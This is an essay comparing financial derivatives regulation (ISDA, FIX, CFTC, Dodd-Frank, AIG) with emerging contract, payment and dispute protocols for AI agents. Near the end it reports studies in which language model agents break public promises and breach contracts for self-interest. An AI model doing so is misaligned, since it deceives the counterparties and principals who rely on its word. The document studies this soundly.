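A futures contract fixes a price today for something the parties will deliver or settle later. American law generally required futures to trade on an exchange approved by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator. A swap also shifts the risk of a price change from one party to another, so a court might have decided that it was a future. A firm that had lost money on a swap could then have argued that the contract was illegal and refused to pay, leaving the dealer in the same position as the London banks whose swaps with local councils turned out to be void.

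In July 1989 the CFTC announced that it would not regulate swaps as futures if they met certain conditions. The CFTC's *Exemption for Bilateral Transactions* (2000) reprints the policy statement. The main conditions were:

- The parties negotiate the material terms, and their agreement is not fully standardized.
- Unless there is a default, neither party can end the swap without the other's consent.
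- No clearing house backs the swap, and the parties do not routinely rely on a margin system designed to eliminate credit risk.
- The parties enter into the swap in connection with their line of business, and nobody markets it to the general public.

These conditions kept dealers from building an unapproved exchange. The CFTC accepted master agreements as long as the two parties tailored the material terms. ISDA's form could meet that test, because the parties set each trade's amount, rate and dates in a separate Confirmation.

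In 1992, Congress explicitly authorized the CFTC to grant exemptions, and the CFTC used this power for swaps in January 1993. The exemption applied retroactively to October 1974, so it also protected swaps that firms had already made. It was open to banks, insurers, governments and companies with more than $10 million in assets, among others. Fraud and manipulation remained illegal. Exempt swaps could not be interchangeable contracts with standardized economic terms, and each party's creditworthiness had to matter to the deal.

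ISDA's success made the ban on standardized terms harder to comply with. Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* argues that master agreements had made swaps increasingly uniform by the mid-1990s. It quotes Michael Greenberger, a law professor and former CFTC official, who testified that swaps had become standardized enough to trade electronically like futures. Dealers could reply that the CFTC looked only at economic terms such as the amount, maturity and rate, so two swaps could share every legal clause and still comply. That reply would have been weaker if a dealer had sold the same five-year swap to a hundred clients.

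In May 1998 the CFTC published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, which asked for public comment on whether the exemptions still suited the market. It cites an ISDA survey showing $28.7 trillion of interest rate and currency contracts outstanding in mid-1997, 154 percent more than at the end of 1994. The CFTC set no capital requirements for firms in this market and did not require them to keep records or report their trades. Its 75 questions covered all three subjects, as well as whether industry bodies such as ISDA could supervise the market, either voluntarily or under CFTC oversight. Although the CFTC proposed no new rules, Commissioner Barbara Holum dissented because some of the regulation under discussion might not suit an OTC market.

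In 1999, a working group of federal financial regulators recommended that swaps no longer have to avoid standardized terms. Congress generally followed the group's recommendations in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*. The Act exempted swaps between sophisticated parties from most of the law on futures, so dealers no longer had to worry that making their contracts more uniform would make them illegal.

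### Pressure to clear a backlog

Regulators supervised most of the dealers, even though they did not regulate the swaps. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York used its influence as a supervisor in 2005, when dealers had fallen far behind in confirming credit derivative trades. *Credit Derivatives* (2007), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes what happened.

Large firms averaged 644 credit derivative trades a week in 2004 and 1,450 in 2005, and they still confirmed many of them by fax. At the end of September 2005, the 14 largest dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, more than they had made that month. About 63,000 of these had been unconfirmed for more than 90 days.

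Hedge funds added to the backlog by transferring their trades, often without telling the dealer on the other side. A fund that had bought protection from dealer A and wanted to leave the trade early could transfer its side to dealer B to avoid a fee A might charge. A might find out only when B sent the next quarterly payment. These transfers made up 13 percent of trading volume but 40 percent of trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days.

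ISDA's Master Agreement already required a dealer's written consent to a transfer. But if a dealer enforced the clause, the fund could take its business to one that didn't. All the dealers would have been better off if everyone had enforced it, but none wanted to go first. ISDA had published a standard transfer agreement in 2002 and guidance in 2004, but transfers without consent continued. No single regulator could solve the problem, because none supervised all 14 dealers or had figures for the whole industry.

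In September 2005 the New York Fed called a meeting of the dealers and their American, British, German and Swiss regulators. The dealers agreed to reduce the backlog by set dates and to send monthly figures to a data company, which gave regulators the combined totals.

| End of month | Target reduction | Trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | – | 97,650 | – |
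| January 2006 | 30 percent | 45,288 | 54 percent |
| April 2006 | 50 percent | 27,405 | 72 percent |
| June 2006 | 70 percent | 15,997 | 84 percent |
| October 2006 | – | 5,558 | 94 percent |

To clear old trades, staff from two firms would meet in person and compare records until they had reconciled nearly all of them. The dealers relied more on software for new trades, and the share they confirmed electronically rose from 46 to 85 percent in 13 months.

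Shortly before the New York meeting, ISDA issued a protocol to deal with the transfers. A fund that signed it agreed to get the original dealer's consent to a transfer, which it could do by email. Some funds worried that dealers would be slow to answer, so the dealers promised to reply within two hours. About 2,000 market participants had signed by the end of November. Dealers could also check on each other, because if one accepted a transfer without the original dealer's consent, the original dealer would eventually discover it and know which dealer was responsible.

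The New York Fed did not issue a rule. Dealers told GAO that the regulators' involvement had persuaded some clients to sign the protocol and had sped up automation. But the regulators had to keep pressing. By March 2007 the number of trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days was back up to 11,940, partly because trading had grown and four more dealers were reporting. A year later 18 banks made further commitments, according to Finextra's *Fed warns of persistent processing problems in OTC derivatives market* (2008).

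Judging from the dealers' experience, AI developers could face a similar problem. If one developer's agents refused to deal with any agent that could not prove its authority, customers might switch to a developer whose agents didn't require proof. A public body with some influence over all the developers might help by bringing them together.

### Mandates after the crisis

In September 2009, G20 leaders agreed that standardized OTC derivatives should go through clearing houses and that firms should report their trades to central databases. They later added margin requirements for trades that did not go through a clearing house. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided the legal basis for these rules.

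Dodd-Frank repealed the earlier exemptions, effective July 2011. The CFTC had not yet finished defining terms such as "swap" and "swap dealer", so it granted temporary relief from provisions that might otherwise have applied to existing kinds of trades.

The clearing requirement reversed the policy of 1989, when a swap could qualify for exemption only if it didn't go through a clearing house. Since 2013, dealers and many investment funds have had to clear the most common interest rate swaps and index credit default swaps. Suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 100 and C owes A 90. Close-out netting between two parties can't reduce these debts, because each pair has only one. A clearing house that takes over all three contracts collects 10 from A and pays 10 to C, while B pays and receives nothing. The clearing house also requires margin from its members and can see each member's total position in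 the contracts it clears. But if it failed, all its members would be hurt at once.

Companies that use swaps to hedge business risks can generally opt out of clearing. When the CFTC (2012) wrote this exception, some commenters wanted it for everyone except dealers and other major swap firms, while an association of Idaho fuel sellers wanted to limit it to businesses that handle the commodity involved. The company in the introduction could probably use the exception to keep its tailored swap with the bank.

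Since September 2016, starting with the largest dealers, regulators have required firms to post margin on trades that don't go through a clearing house. Regulators decided how safe the trades had to be but let firms calculate initial margin with a model, and the industry developed one through ISDA, called SIMM.

The third requirement is reporting. In the United States, one party to a swap usually reports it to a data repository. The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), adopted in 2012, also requires clearing, margin and reporting, but generally makes both parties report. If their reports on the same swap differ, regulators can see that there is an error, although they may not know which report to believe.

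Many swaps cross borders, so two sets of rules can apply to one trade. *Transnational Legal Ordering and Regulatory Conflict* (Buxbaum, 2016) notes that at the end of 2015, less than 24 percent of credit default swaps by notional amount were between a dealer and a counterparty in the dealer's home country. Buxbaum concludes that the financial crisis did not lead countries to adopt shared substantive rules. The private contract remained more uniform across countries than the public law governing swaps.

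Clearing also changed which private contracts firms used. Rauterberg and Verstein point out that clients that clear swaps in the United States rely on agreements designed for futures accounts instead of ISDA's documents. This confused some firms, so ISDA and the Futures Industry Association published a standard addendum for cleared swaps.

### Giving up the right to leave

After Lehman's holding company failed, most counterparties of its main American derivatives subsidiary terminated their contracts within weeks. Governments wanted more time to move a failing bank's contracts to a healthy firm. Dodd-Frank created a procedure for large financial companies that generally prevents counterparties from using the failure as grounds to terminate until 5 p.m. on the next business day. If the contracts move to a sound firm by then, the counterparties lose the right to terminate on those grounds.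 The European Union adopted a similar delay in 2014.

A national law may not bind a foreign court. Suppose an American bank fails and one of its counterparties has a contract with it under English law. An English court might let the counterparty terminate immediately, even if American law requires a delay. If the contract itself includes the delay, the court can enforce it as a term both parties agreed to.

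ISDA drafted the necessary amendment at the request of regulators, and 18 large banks signed up to it in late 2014. The protocol also addressed the problem that Lehman's guarantees had caused by limiting the right to terminate trades with a subsidiary just because its parent had gone bankrupt. A new version in 2015 extended the terms to repo trades and securities lending.

Large banks had some reason to accept the change, because their supervisors wanted it and each bank would benefit from the delay if it failed. An investment fund would lose a right and gain little, because most of the benefit would go to the rest of the financial system. Fund managers also argued that they could not voluntarily give up rights that belonged to their clients.

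In 2017 American bank regulators made the terms compulsory for the largest banks. They did not need authority over the funds, because a fund that wanted new trades with one of these banks generally had to accept the delay for its existing trades with that bank too. A fund could do this by signing an ISDA protocol or by amending its contracts individually under somewhat different conditions.

Regulators asked ISDA to write the terms, which produced language that fitted existing contracts but also gave banks influence over the details of a rule meant to control them. The main protection was that regulators decided what the terms had to achieve and which protocols would satisfy the rule. ISDA could not have imposed the change by itself.

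### Reports in an industry format

Regulators also use industry standards to collect information. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision, requires brokers to report most corporate bond trades. Brokers can send each report as a FIX message called a "trade capture report" (message type AE), and FINRA's system replies with an acceptance or rejection.

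Since 2018, Europe's MiFID II rules have required investment firms to identify the person or algorithm responsible for an investment decision in their transaction reports. FIX has a code for the role of investment decision maker and a separate field for the kind of party in that role, where 22 means an algorithm and 24 a natural person. Firms can pass this information along with an order instead of reconstructing it later. The field resembles the one that the FIX association's AI working group has proposed for machine-led decisions, but it does not record why the algorithm chose the trade.

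A regulator that accepts reports in FIX spares firms from building another format from scratch, and can more easily compare the reports with the messages the firms exchanged during trading. But the FIX association's members control changes to the standard, and many of them are firms that the regulator supervises. Those firms have little reason to move quickly on a new field that would expose their own poor service.

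Firms' inconsistent use of tags is a problem for regulators too, because a regulator that processes millions of reports a day may miscount them. FINRA reduces this risk by publishing its own specification of which fields and values brokers should use. ISDA's Digital Regulatory Reporting raises a similar problem for derivatives, because it standardizes the interpretation of the rules as well as the format.

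### Did governments choose private regulation?

Rauterberg and Verstein argue that the American and British governments consciously chose to regulate derivatives through ISDA and the British Bankers' Association. One piece of evidence is a 1993 report in which the Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers, officials and economists, recommended practices for the industry and advised against new state regulation. Officers of JP Morgan and ISDA helped direct the report. American courts have relied on ISDA's standards in more than 80 published cases, and New York's insurance law mentions ISDA documents in its definition of a credit default swap.

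Some writers go further and claim that ISDA wrote the 2000 Act. If so, that could show that Congress trusted ISDA as a regulator, or that the industry had captured Congress.

Rauterberg and Verstein compare swaps with commodity futures. American law largely allowed futures trading on inside information, and no private body effectively prohibited it. They see this as a real gap in regulation. Swap dealers, by contrast, had detailed rules about their contracts, and most large dealers were also banks or other financial firms with public supervisors.

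The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, took the opposite view. It concluded that "sweeping deregulation" had effectively eliminated government regulation of OTC derivatives, including capital and margin requirements (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2011). Greenberger (2010) also blames unregulated derivatives, arguing that they make firms too big to fail.

This dispute is partly about the definition of regulation, but the answer affects policy. Almost any rule may look like an improvement if a market had none before. Where private rules already existed, reformers should compare their proposals with those rules and ask what might be lost. Rauterberg and Verstein are persuasive on this point, and the confusion over documents for cleared swaps illustrates it well.

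Rauterberg and Verstein's claim that governments chose ISDA as a regulator is harder to accept. When the SEC relies on FINRA, the law gives FINRA duties and lets the SEC review its rules. The 2000 Act left ISDA free to write contracts, but it set up no similar arrangement and did not make ISDA responsible for the safety of the market. Rauterberg and Verstein acknowledge that governments mostly mentioned or borrowed ISDA's standards without formally naming it as a standard setter.

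### AIG and the total of its promises

AIG, the insurer that the American government rescued in September 2008, shows why that responsibility mattered. AIG's swaps on mortgage securities were enforceable, and as the securities lost value and rating agencies downgraded AIG, its counterparties demanded the collateral it had promised. By 16 September its losses on the main group of these swaps exceeded $33.9 billion, and it had posted $22.4 billion. The Federal Reserve agreed that day to lend it up to $85 billion.

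ISDA's standard contract did not limit how much protection AIG could sell. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion of capital sells $1 billion of protection to each of 40 banks. Each bank sees a strong insurer and a manageable contract, but cannot learn about the other 39 contracts from its own. If all the insured bonds lose 30 percent of their value, the insurer owes $12 billion, which is more than its capital.

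The commission concluded that AIG failed primarily because it sold so much protection without posting initial collateral, setting aside capital or hedging. Initial margin would have required AIG to post money each time it sold protection. A deposit of 5 percent on $400 billion of protection, for example, would have tied up $20 billion before any security lost value. Trade reports could have shown regulators how much protection AIG had sold. A clearing house might have helped less, because many of AIG's contracts covered unusual mortgage securities that would have been hard to clear.

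AIG also had problems outside its swaps business. Its life insurance companies had lent out securities and put much of the cash they received into mortgage investments, then could not easily repay the borrowers who wanted their cash back. It is uncertain how much direct damage a default on the swaps would have done. Each of the largest counterparties had an exposure of less than 10 percent of its equity capital, although a default could have spread losses in other ways.

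AIG had a public supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw the group because it owned a savings bank. Congress abolished that agency after it performed poorly in the crisis. This supports Rauterberg and Verstein's point that bad regulation is different from no regulation. But it doesn't show that private rules made up for the bad regulation. ISDA's rules governed how AIG made and secured each promise, while neither ISDA nor the public supervisor effectively limited how much AIG promised in total.

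ISDA was poorly placed to set such a limit. It could not inspect its members' books, and competing dealers who agreed through ISDA to cap one another's sales could have faced challenges under competition law. A public authority could demand the information and impose capital or margin requirements on everyone.

The same gap could appear with AI agents, although this is an inference from AIG's case. A company's purchasing agent might make 10,000 authorized, enforceable agreements of $1,000 each when the company has only $2 million to spend. Each seller could verify its own agreement without knowing that the company had promised $10 million in total.

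## Contract and dispute standards now offered for AI agents

Several groups are writing standards for deals that companies' AI agents make with each other. Some cover the messages agents exchange or the money an agent may spend, while newer ones cover contract terms and disputes. Outside the FIX association's own work on trading agents, no author seems to have proposed ISDA or FIX as a model for such standards, so the comparisons with finance are inferences.

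### Messages and spending limits

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. According to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), A2A reached version 1.0 in April 2026 and more than 150 organizations support it.

An A2A agent publishes a card that identifies it and lists what it can do. Another agent can then send it a task. As *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) explains, both agents track whether the task is submitted, in progress, complete, failed or waiting for a person's authorization. These states resemble those of a FIX order. Like FIX, A2A does not oblige anyone to perform. If an agent marks a translation as complete and the translation is useless, the customer has to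 seek a remedy outside the protocol.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digitally signed mandates to limit what an agent may spend for a user (*Web3 x AI Agents*, 2025). A hospital could sign a mandate for one scanner costing up to $190,000. The seller could check the mandate before taking the order, and would then have evidence from the hospital instead of relying on the agent's assurance.

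PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The consumer has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket.

Payment companies also have competing ways to identify agents. In September 2026, Ant International, Visa and Mastercard agreed to make theirs work together, but Vaughn (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, found no specification, governing body or timeline for the agreement.

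### The Legal Context Protocol

In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers private dispute resolution, and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that serves the legal industry, launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP). It gives agents a standard way to find the terms of a purchase and prove later what those terms were. A Legal Context Protocol draft from before the launch defines four levels, and a seller can choose how far to go:

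| Level | What happens | What it helps to prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | The seller posts a link to its terms at a known address | The terms were available | Which version applied |
| 2. Provable | The seller supplies a hash of the terms, which goes into the record of the purchase | The exact text | Whether the buyer expressly agreed |
| 3. Signed | The buyer digitally signs the hash | Whose key accepted the terms | Whether the agent had authority to sign |
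| 4. Integrated | The seller adds links to services such as arbitration or escrow | Where the parties agreed to take a dispute | Whether the loser will pay |

Level 1 takes little work. *The Standard*, the Legal Context Protocol's core text, requires a small file at the same place on every seller's website, with one mandatory field that links to the terms. The terms must be in a separate file that an agent can download, such as a PDF, because a web page can change each time it loads.

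A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. LCP uses SHA-256, which produces a 64-character hash. Changing even a comma in the terms produces a completely different hash. At level 2, the buyer's agent downloads the terms, calculates the hash and compares it with the one the seller supplied. Each side keeps a copy of the terms, and either can repeat the calculation years later. The terms can't be recovered from the hash, so it is of little use if both sides lose their copies.

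A hash solves a problem with level 1. An agent may reuse a seller's small file for up to 24 hours, and the seller could replace its terms during that time. Without a hash, the two sides might later produce different documents, and whoever kept better records would have the advantage.

At level 4, payment can depend on delivery. With escrow, a neutral third party holds the buyer's money until the seller performs. The specification provides only the link to an escrow service, so the parties must choose the service and agree on the conditions for releasing the money.

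### A disputed scanner

The Legal Context Protocol's *In Practice* works through an invented purchase by Meridian, an American hospital group. Its agent wants to buy an MRI scanner from MedTech, a German manufacturer:

1. The agent reads MedTech's file. It finds the terms, their hash, a requirement to accept them explicitly, and a clause sending disputes to arbitration in New York.
2. It negotiates the price of a Model 7500 down from $189,500 to $185,000.
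3. It downloads the terms, confirms that the hash matches and saves a copy.
4. It signs the terms for Meridian and pays. The receipt includes the hash.
5. Seven weeks later MedTech delivers a Model 5000, a weaker scanner that sells for $95,000. MedTech insists that this is what Meridian ordered, because its own records say only "MRI Scanner".
6. Meridian starts an arbitration. The arbitrator orders MedTech to deliver the right model within 45 days, or refund the $185,000 and pay another $15,000 in damages.

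The hash is less useful in this case than the example suggests, because it identifies MedTech's general terms and the dispute is about which scanner Meridian bought. The best evidence is a checkout authorization, signed by MedTech, that names the Model 7500. An outside provider also kept records of the six negotiation messages. In ISDA's system, the general terms would correspond to the Master Agreement and the signed authorization to a Confirmation. If a seller stopped at level 2, its buyer could prove the terms but might have trouble proving what it had ordered.

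In the example, a lawsuit across borders would cost an estimated $50,000 to $200,000 in legal fees and take one to two years. The example gives no figure for the arbitration. Meridian could afford a substantial fee to settle the $90,000 difference between the two models, but nobody would arbitrate over a $20 purchase. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* acknowledges this and suggests having a third party check deliveries before or around the time of payment when purchases are small and numerous.

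Winning the arbitration does not guarantee that Meridian gets paid either. If MedTech refuses to pay, Meridian needs a German court to enforce the award, and if MedTech is insolvent, Meridian has to claim alongside MedTech's other creditors. Escrow would have protected Meridian better. If the escrow provider had held the $185,000 until Meridian inspected the scanner, MedTech would have had to deliver the right model to get paid.

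*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a settlement standard called ARS for this part of a deal. ARS defines the steps for locking and releasing escrow, posting collateral, filing a claim and reimbursing a customer. It is the closest of these proposals to ISDA's credit support annex. But it leaves risk estimates to separate models, so two companies could still disagree about how much collateral an agent's promise requires. ISDA's members reduced such disagreements by sharing one margin model, SIMM.

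### What the protocol leaves to others

LCP does not standardize the terms themselves, so each seller can publish a different contract, and an agent has to interpret each one. Users of ISDA's form, by contrast, benefit from shared legal opinions and from court rulings on clauses that appear in everyone's contract. Another seller's customers may learn very little from a ruling on MedTech's warranty. The exception is the dispute clause, which can carry an identifier showing that it matches a published standard text.

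The terms also come mainly from the seller. An agent may negotiate, but LCP has no common form for buyers to propose. ISDA's form at least had to be acceptable to dealers who might be on either side of a swap.

It's unclear how courts will treat an agent's acceptance. American law already recognizes contracts that electronic agents form without human review. But the rules on accepting terms just by using a website were developed for people, and the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* notes that no binding authority settles whether an agent's purchase on those terms commits its principal. A level 3 signature makes acceptance easier to prove, but it doesn't settle whether the agent had authority. Consumer law can also override a term the buyer signed.

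Bridget McCormack, then president of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), discussed LCP on a podcast. The summary of the AAA's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* states that LCP does not solve hallucinations, model mistakes or problems of authority. If Meridian's agent had ordered the wrong scanner, accurate records would have helped MedTech.

PYMNTS describes the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) as halting riskier choices until a person approves them, but the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* says that LCP does not slow or block a deal. Presumably the halt comes from the buyer's own software, which can follow a policy on what the agent may accept.

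There is little evidence that the Legal Context Protocol is in use. The launch announcement, which Cejvan (2026) reprints in *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, gives no number of users or transactions. Besides the two stewards, it names 17 founding contributors, including Google, IBM and the payments company Circle. Some contributors describe future plans, such as the software company UiPath, which looks forward to "exploring" uses in regulated industries. Integra has built a reference implementation, described in the protocol's *Appendix A*, but no real dispute seems to have tested the records it produces.

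Both stewards could gain from wide adoption, since the AAA administers arbitrations and Integra supplies the supporting technology. The specification lets parties choose other providers, and anyone may use it for free. The stewards plan to hand it to a neutral foundation, as Google did with A2A.

### Who answers for an unexpected order

LCP can show which terms an agent accepted. The European Law Institute (ELI), an association of lawyers and legal scholars, and the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) are writing terms that assign responsibility for what an automated system does. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated 28 May 2026, which ELI's governing bodies had not yet approved.

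Two businesses would put these terms in a framework agreement that governs their later transactions, as a Master Agreement does. An online marketplace could also put them in its contract with users, to govern deals between users. The terms cover only automated contracting, so the parties still need a wider contract for matters such as payment and delivery.

The businesses first decide which systems may act for them. They can list particular systems, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. The draft offers three outcomes if a business uses a system that doesn't qualify: the agreement doesn't cover what the system did, the business is in breach, or the business is responsible for the system's acts and must compensate the other side for any loss.

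Each side also promises not to challenge a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did. Either side can still challenge it on other grounds, such as a lack of legal power to make the contract. English councils lacked the power to make swaps in the 1980s, and using an AI agent would not have changed that.

The general rule on attribution is that a party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The draft then offers four ways to treat an "unexpected outcome". Take a retailer whose framework agreement limits each order to 2,000 chairs. Its agent orders 10,000 at $50 each, and the supplier accepts:

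| Option | Is the retailer bound by the order? |
|---|---|
| A | No, if the order meets the contract's definition of an unexpected outcome |
| B | Yes, unless the retailer promptly objects that it could not reasonably have expected the order, and the supplier agrees to release it |
| C | No, but the retailer must promptly reject the order, or may promptly choose to accept it |
| D | No, if the retailer promptly rejects the order, but yes if it fails to do so |

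Option C lets the retailer benefit from price changes that happen before it has to decide. If the price of chairs rises to $55, it can accept the order and gain $50,000. If the price falls to $45, it can reject the order and buy elsewhere. Option D has a similar effect, because the retailer can accept by staying silent. Requiring prompt notice limits this advantage, though prices in some markets can move a lot in an hour. Options C and D give the choice to the party whose system went wrong, whereas ISDA's form lets the party that is not in default choose whether to end a trade.

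The definition of "unexpected" matters just as much. The parties can measure an order against limits in their contract, against what they could reasonably expect, or against the settings the user gave its system. The first test is the easiest to apply, because both sides know the 2,000-chair limit. The third is harder, because the supplier may not see the retailer's settings, and then it can't tell whether an order for 1,500 chairs is safe to accept. Another draft term reduces this problem by requiring each party to make its settings match the contract.

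UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text that countries can adopt as legislation, sets a stricter default. Unless the parties agree on another procedure, it attributes a system's act to the person who uses the system. Under the Model Law, nobody can deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. A court in a country that adopts it might therefore have to decide how far options A, C and D are allowed.

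### A head agreement between companies

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) offers the proposal closest to an ISDA Master Agreement. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register each AI agent and link it to a person or company legally responsible for it. Two companies would then sign a Cross-Enterprise Relationship Contract governing what their agents may ask of each other.

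The contract can have three tiers. The first, a root-level contract that Blycha and colleagues call the "head agreement", covers routine dealings between the two companies. The second covers all the agents that perform one business function, such as reordering hospital supplies. The third covers a single agent with unusual powers, such as one that may buy scanners.

The head agreement must deal with at least these matters:

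- what the agents may do, and which contracts and data they may see
- who bears the risk of loss, and what secures a claim (a guarantee, escrow or insurance)
- who has rights in the data that the agents' activity produces
- what happens if an agent fails
- what triggers the loss of an agent's authority, with any notice and time to put things right
- when the companies may audit and test
- how they resolve disputes

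Software would apply these terms while the agents work. When one company's agent sends a request, a checkpoint compares it with the contract. If the request is outside the permitted scope, the checkpoint rejects it and records the refusal.

For terms that depend on judgment, Blycha and colleagues suggest pairing the legal wording with a definite rule. For example, a duty to order reasonably might come with a limit of 2,000 chairs. The checkpoint would block a larger order at once, and a court could still decide later whether an order for 1,900 was reasonable. The parties then don't have to turn a standard such as ISDA's commercial reasonableness into code. They can also have a person or an AI model compare each act with the legal wording before allowing it.

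A company would use a credential to show others its agent's authority, and could revoke the credential if the agent misbehaved. The other company's checkpoint would refuse the agent once it received notice of the revocation. Without that notice, the credential would work until it expired. An agent that can order $10,000 of goods a minute could order $600,000 of goods if the credential had an hour left, but only $50,000 if it had five minutes left. Under ordinary agency law, the agent's company might have to honor those orders if the seller had no reason to know that the agent had lost its authority. The companies can specify in the head agreement who bears the loss.

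Blycha and colleagues leave out two features of ISDA's contract. They list the subjects a contract should cover but don't supply a complete text, so each pair of companies must write its own terms. Revoking an agent's authority also does not net what the companies already owe each other.

The system is also unfinished. AURA, the protocol through which agents would present their authority, does not yet have a detailed message specification. Blycha and colleagues list a formal specification, a security threat analysis and empirical testing among the work still to be done. Giving notice of a revocation to companies outside any such contract would require legislation.

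*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) also uses the name "Master Contract", but for a contract that covers a single mission. In its example, a currency-trading mission must finish within four hours, and any batch of payments above €50 million needs a person's attention. Another mission would need another contract, whereas an ISDA Master Agreement can govern swaps for decades.

### Draft protocols for disputes

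A few authors have submitted drafts on agents' transactions and disputes to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. These are individual submissions, and the IETF has adopted none of them as a standard. A draft expires after six months unless its author updates it, and the IETF asks readers to cite drafts only as "work in progress".

Kotecha (2025), in *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, proposes common messages for a dispute between agents. In the draft's example, one agent claims $5,000 because another's service took more than 200 milliseconds to respond:

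1. The claimant's agent files the claim with a dispute service, along with evidence such as server logs.
2. The service notifies the other agent, which can admit or deny the claim and file its own.
3. Both sides submit evidence. The service links each step to the previous one with a hash, so that later tampering shows.
4. A panel decides. The panel in the example has two AI judges and one human.
5. The service delivers a signed award in two versions, one for software and one for people.

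Kotecha describes these awards as enforceable and legally binding, but the draft leaves legal procedure, fees and enforcement to others. The protocol therefore standardizes the messages in a dispute, roughly as FIX does for an order. The draft names Consulate, the company where Kotecha works, as its first production user. This version of the draft expired in April 2026.

Other drafts cover the transactions that disputes arise from. *ATXN* (2026) defines a signed record of an exchange between two agents that act for identified principals. It relies on existing contract law, so legislatures would not have to recognize agents as legal persons. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a contract layer that includes escrow and verification. *AGTP-COMMERCE* (2026) lets an agent publish its prices and refund policy, and defines a signed record of what two agents agreed to.

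The proposals' designers have mostly taken their models from the internet and cryptocurrency. LCP's stewards compare their file to robots.txt, which gives search engines instructions about a website. Blycha and colleagues base their registry format on ERC-20, a standard for digital tokens. None of the proposals described above has an equivalent of close-out netting, ISDA's amendment protocols or the Determinations Committees:

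| Working part of ISDA or FIX | Nearest proposal for agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| FIX message format | MCP and A2A | Neither makes anyone responsible for poor work |
| FIX message record | LCP's hash and ATXN's signed record | The hash covers the terms rather than the order, and ATXN is an individual draft |
| Evidence of authority to sign | AP2's mandates and AURA | AP2 mainly covers spending, and AURA is unfinished |
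| Master Agreement | The ELI and UNCITRAL terms and the head agreement | Neither supplies a complete text for two companies to sign |
| Events of default and time to cure | The head agreement's triggers for revoking authority | Each pair of companies must write its own |
| Close-out netting | None | Complete gap |
| Collateral and SIMM | ARS, and LCP's links to escrow | No shared formula for how much to post |
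| Legal opinions | LCP's overview of American and EU law | General information, not advice on a particular contract |
| ISDA protocols | None | Complete gap |
| Courts and arbitration | LCP's dispute clause and the Agentic Dispute Protocol | Enforcement still depends on national law |
| Determinations Committees | None | Complete gap |

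## Where the comparison with AI agents holds and where it fails

The proposals for AI agents lack close-out netting, amendment protocols and a rulings panel. Adding them would be worth the trouble only if ISDA's methods suit agents. The argument that they do has four steps:

1. Competing firms needed promises that would bind their rivals.
2. Industry standards supplied them, with help from courts and legislatures.
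3. AI agents that act for different principals face a similar problem.
4. Similar standards could therefore work for agents.

The argument is an inference from the history of finance, and that history supports the first two steps fairly well. Step 3 depends on whether agents break promises when they benefit from doing so. Step 4 depends on whether agents and their principals meet the conditions that made the standards work for banks.

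### Whether agents keep their word

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes one-shot games in which language model agents publicly announce what they will do and then choose a move. The announcements are not binding. In the introduction's example, an agent could promise to cooperate and then defect for a payoff of 5 instead of 3. The researchers checked every possible set of announcements for chances to gain by breaking a promise, and recorded whether each broken promise helped the agent, the group, both or neither. The main result, given in the paper's subtitle, is that leading models "easily break public promises for self-interest".

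A written contract does not solve this by itself. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language and broke them when it was convenient. The contracts could include duties that lasted over time and depended on later events. Agents breached less often when their instructions prohibited it or when repeated dealings gave them an incentive to perform, but they often gained much less from their deals. The paper concludes that agents will need real institutional incentives, partly because a principal may also profit from its agent's breach.

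Both experiments support step 3. Some newer models may be more reliable, but a company dealing with a stranger's agent can't easily tell which model the agent uses or what instructions it has.

### Why readable code is not enough

Banks could not know a rival's intentions before signing a swap, but the programs in the introduction could read each other's code and cooperate without a court. Readable code does not ensure cooperation, though. Duclaux and colleagues point out that any equilibrium of the ordinary game is still an equilibrium if each player submits a program that always makes the same move. Suppose both programs in the prisoner's dilemma always defect. Replacing one with a cooperative program gains its owner nothing, because the other defects anyway. Both owners get 1, even though each program can read the other's code.

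Reading code reliably is also hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analyzing the code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, and a later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead. Language models have improved on this, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that they could write programs that analyze an opponent's code and adapt to it. But a deployed agent's decisions usually come from a neural network rather than a short program.

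| | Contract | Inspectable code |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A principal that the other side can identify and make pay | Code that the other side can verify, and proof that this code will make the decision |
| When it protects | Mostly after a breach | Before either side acts |
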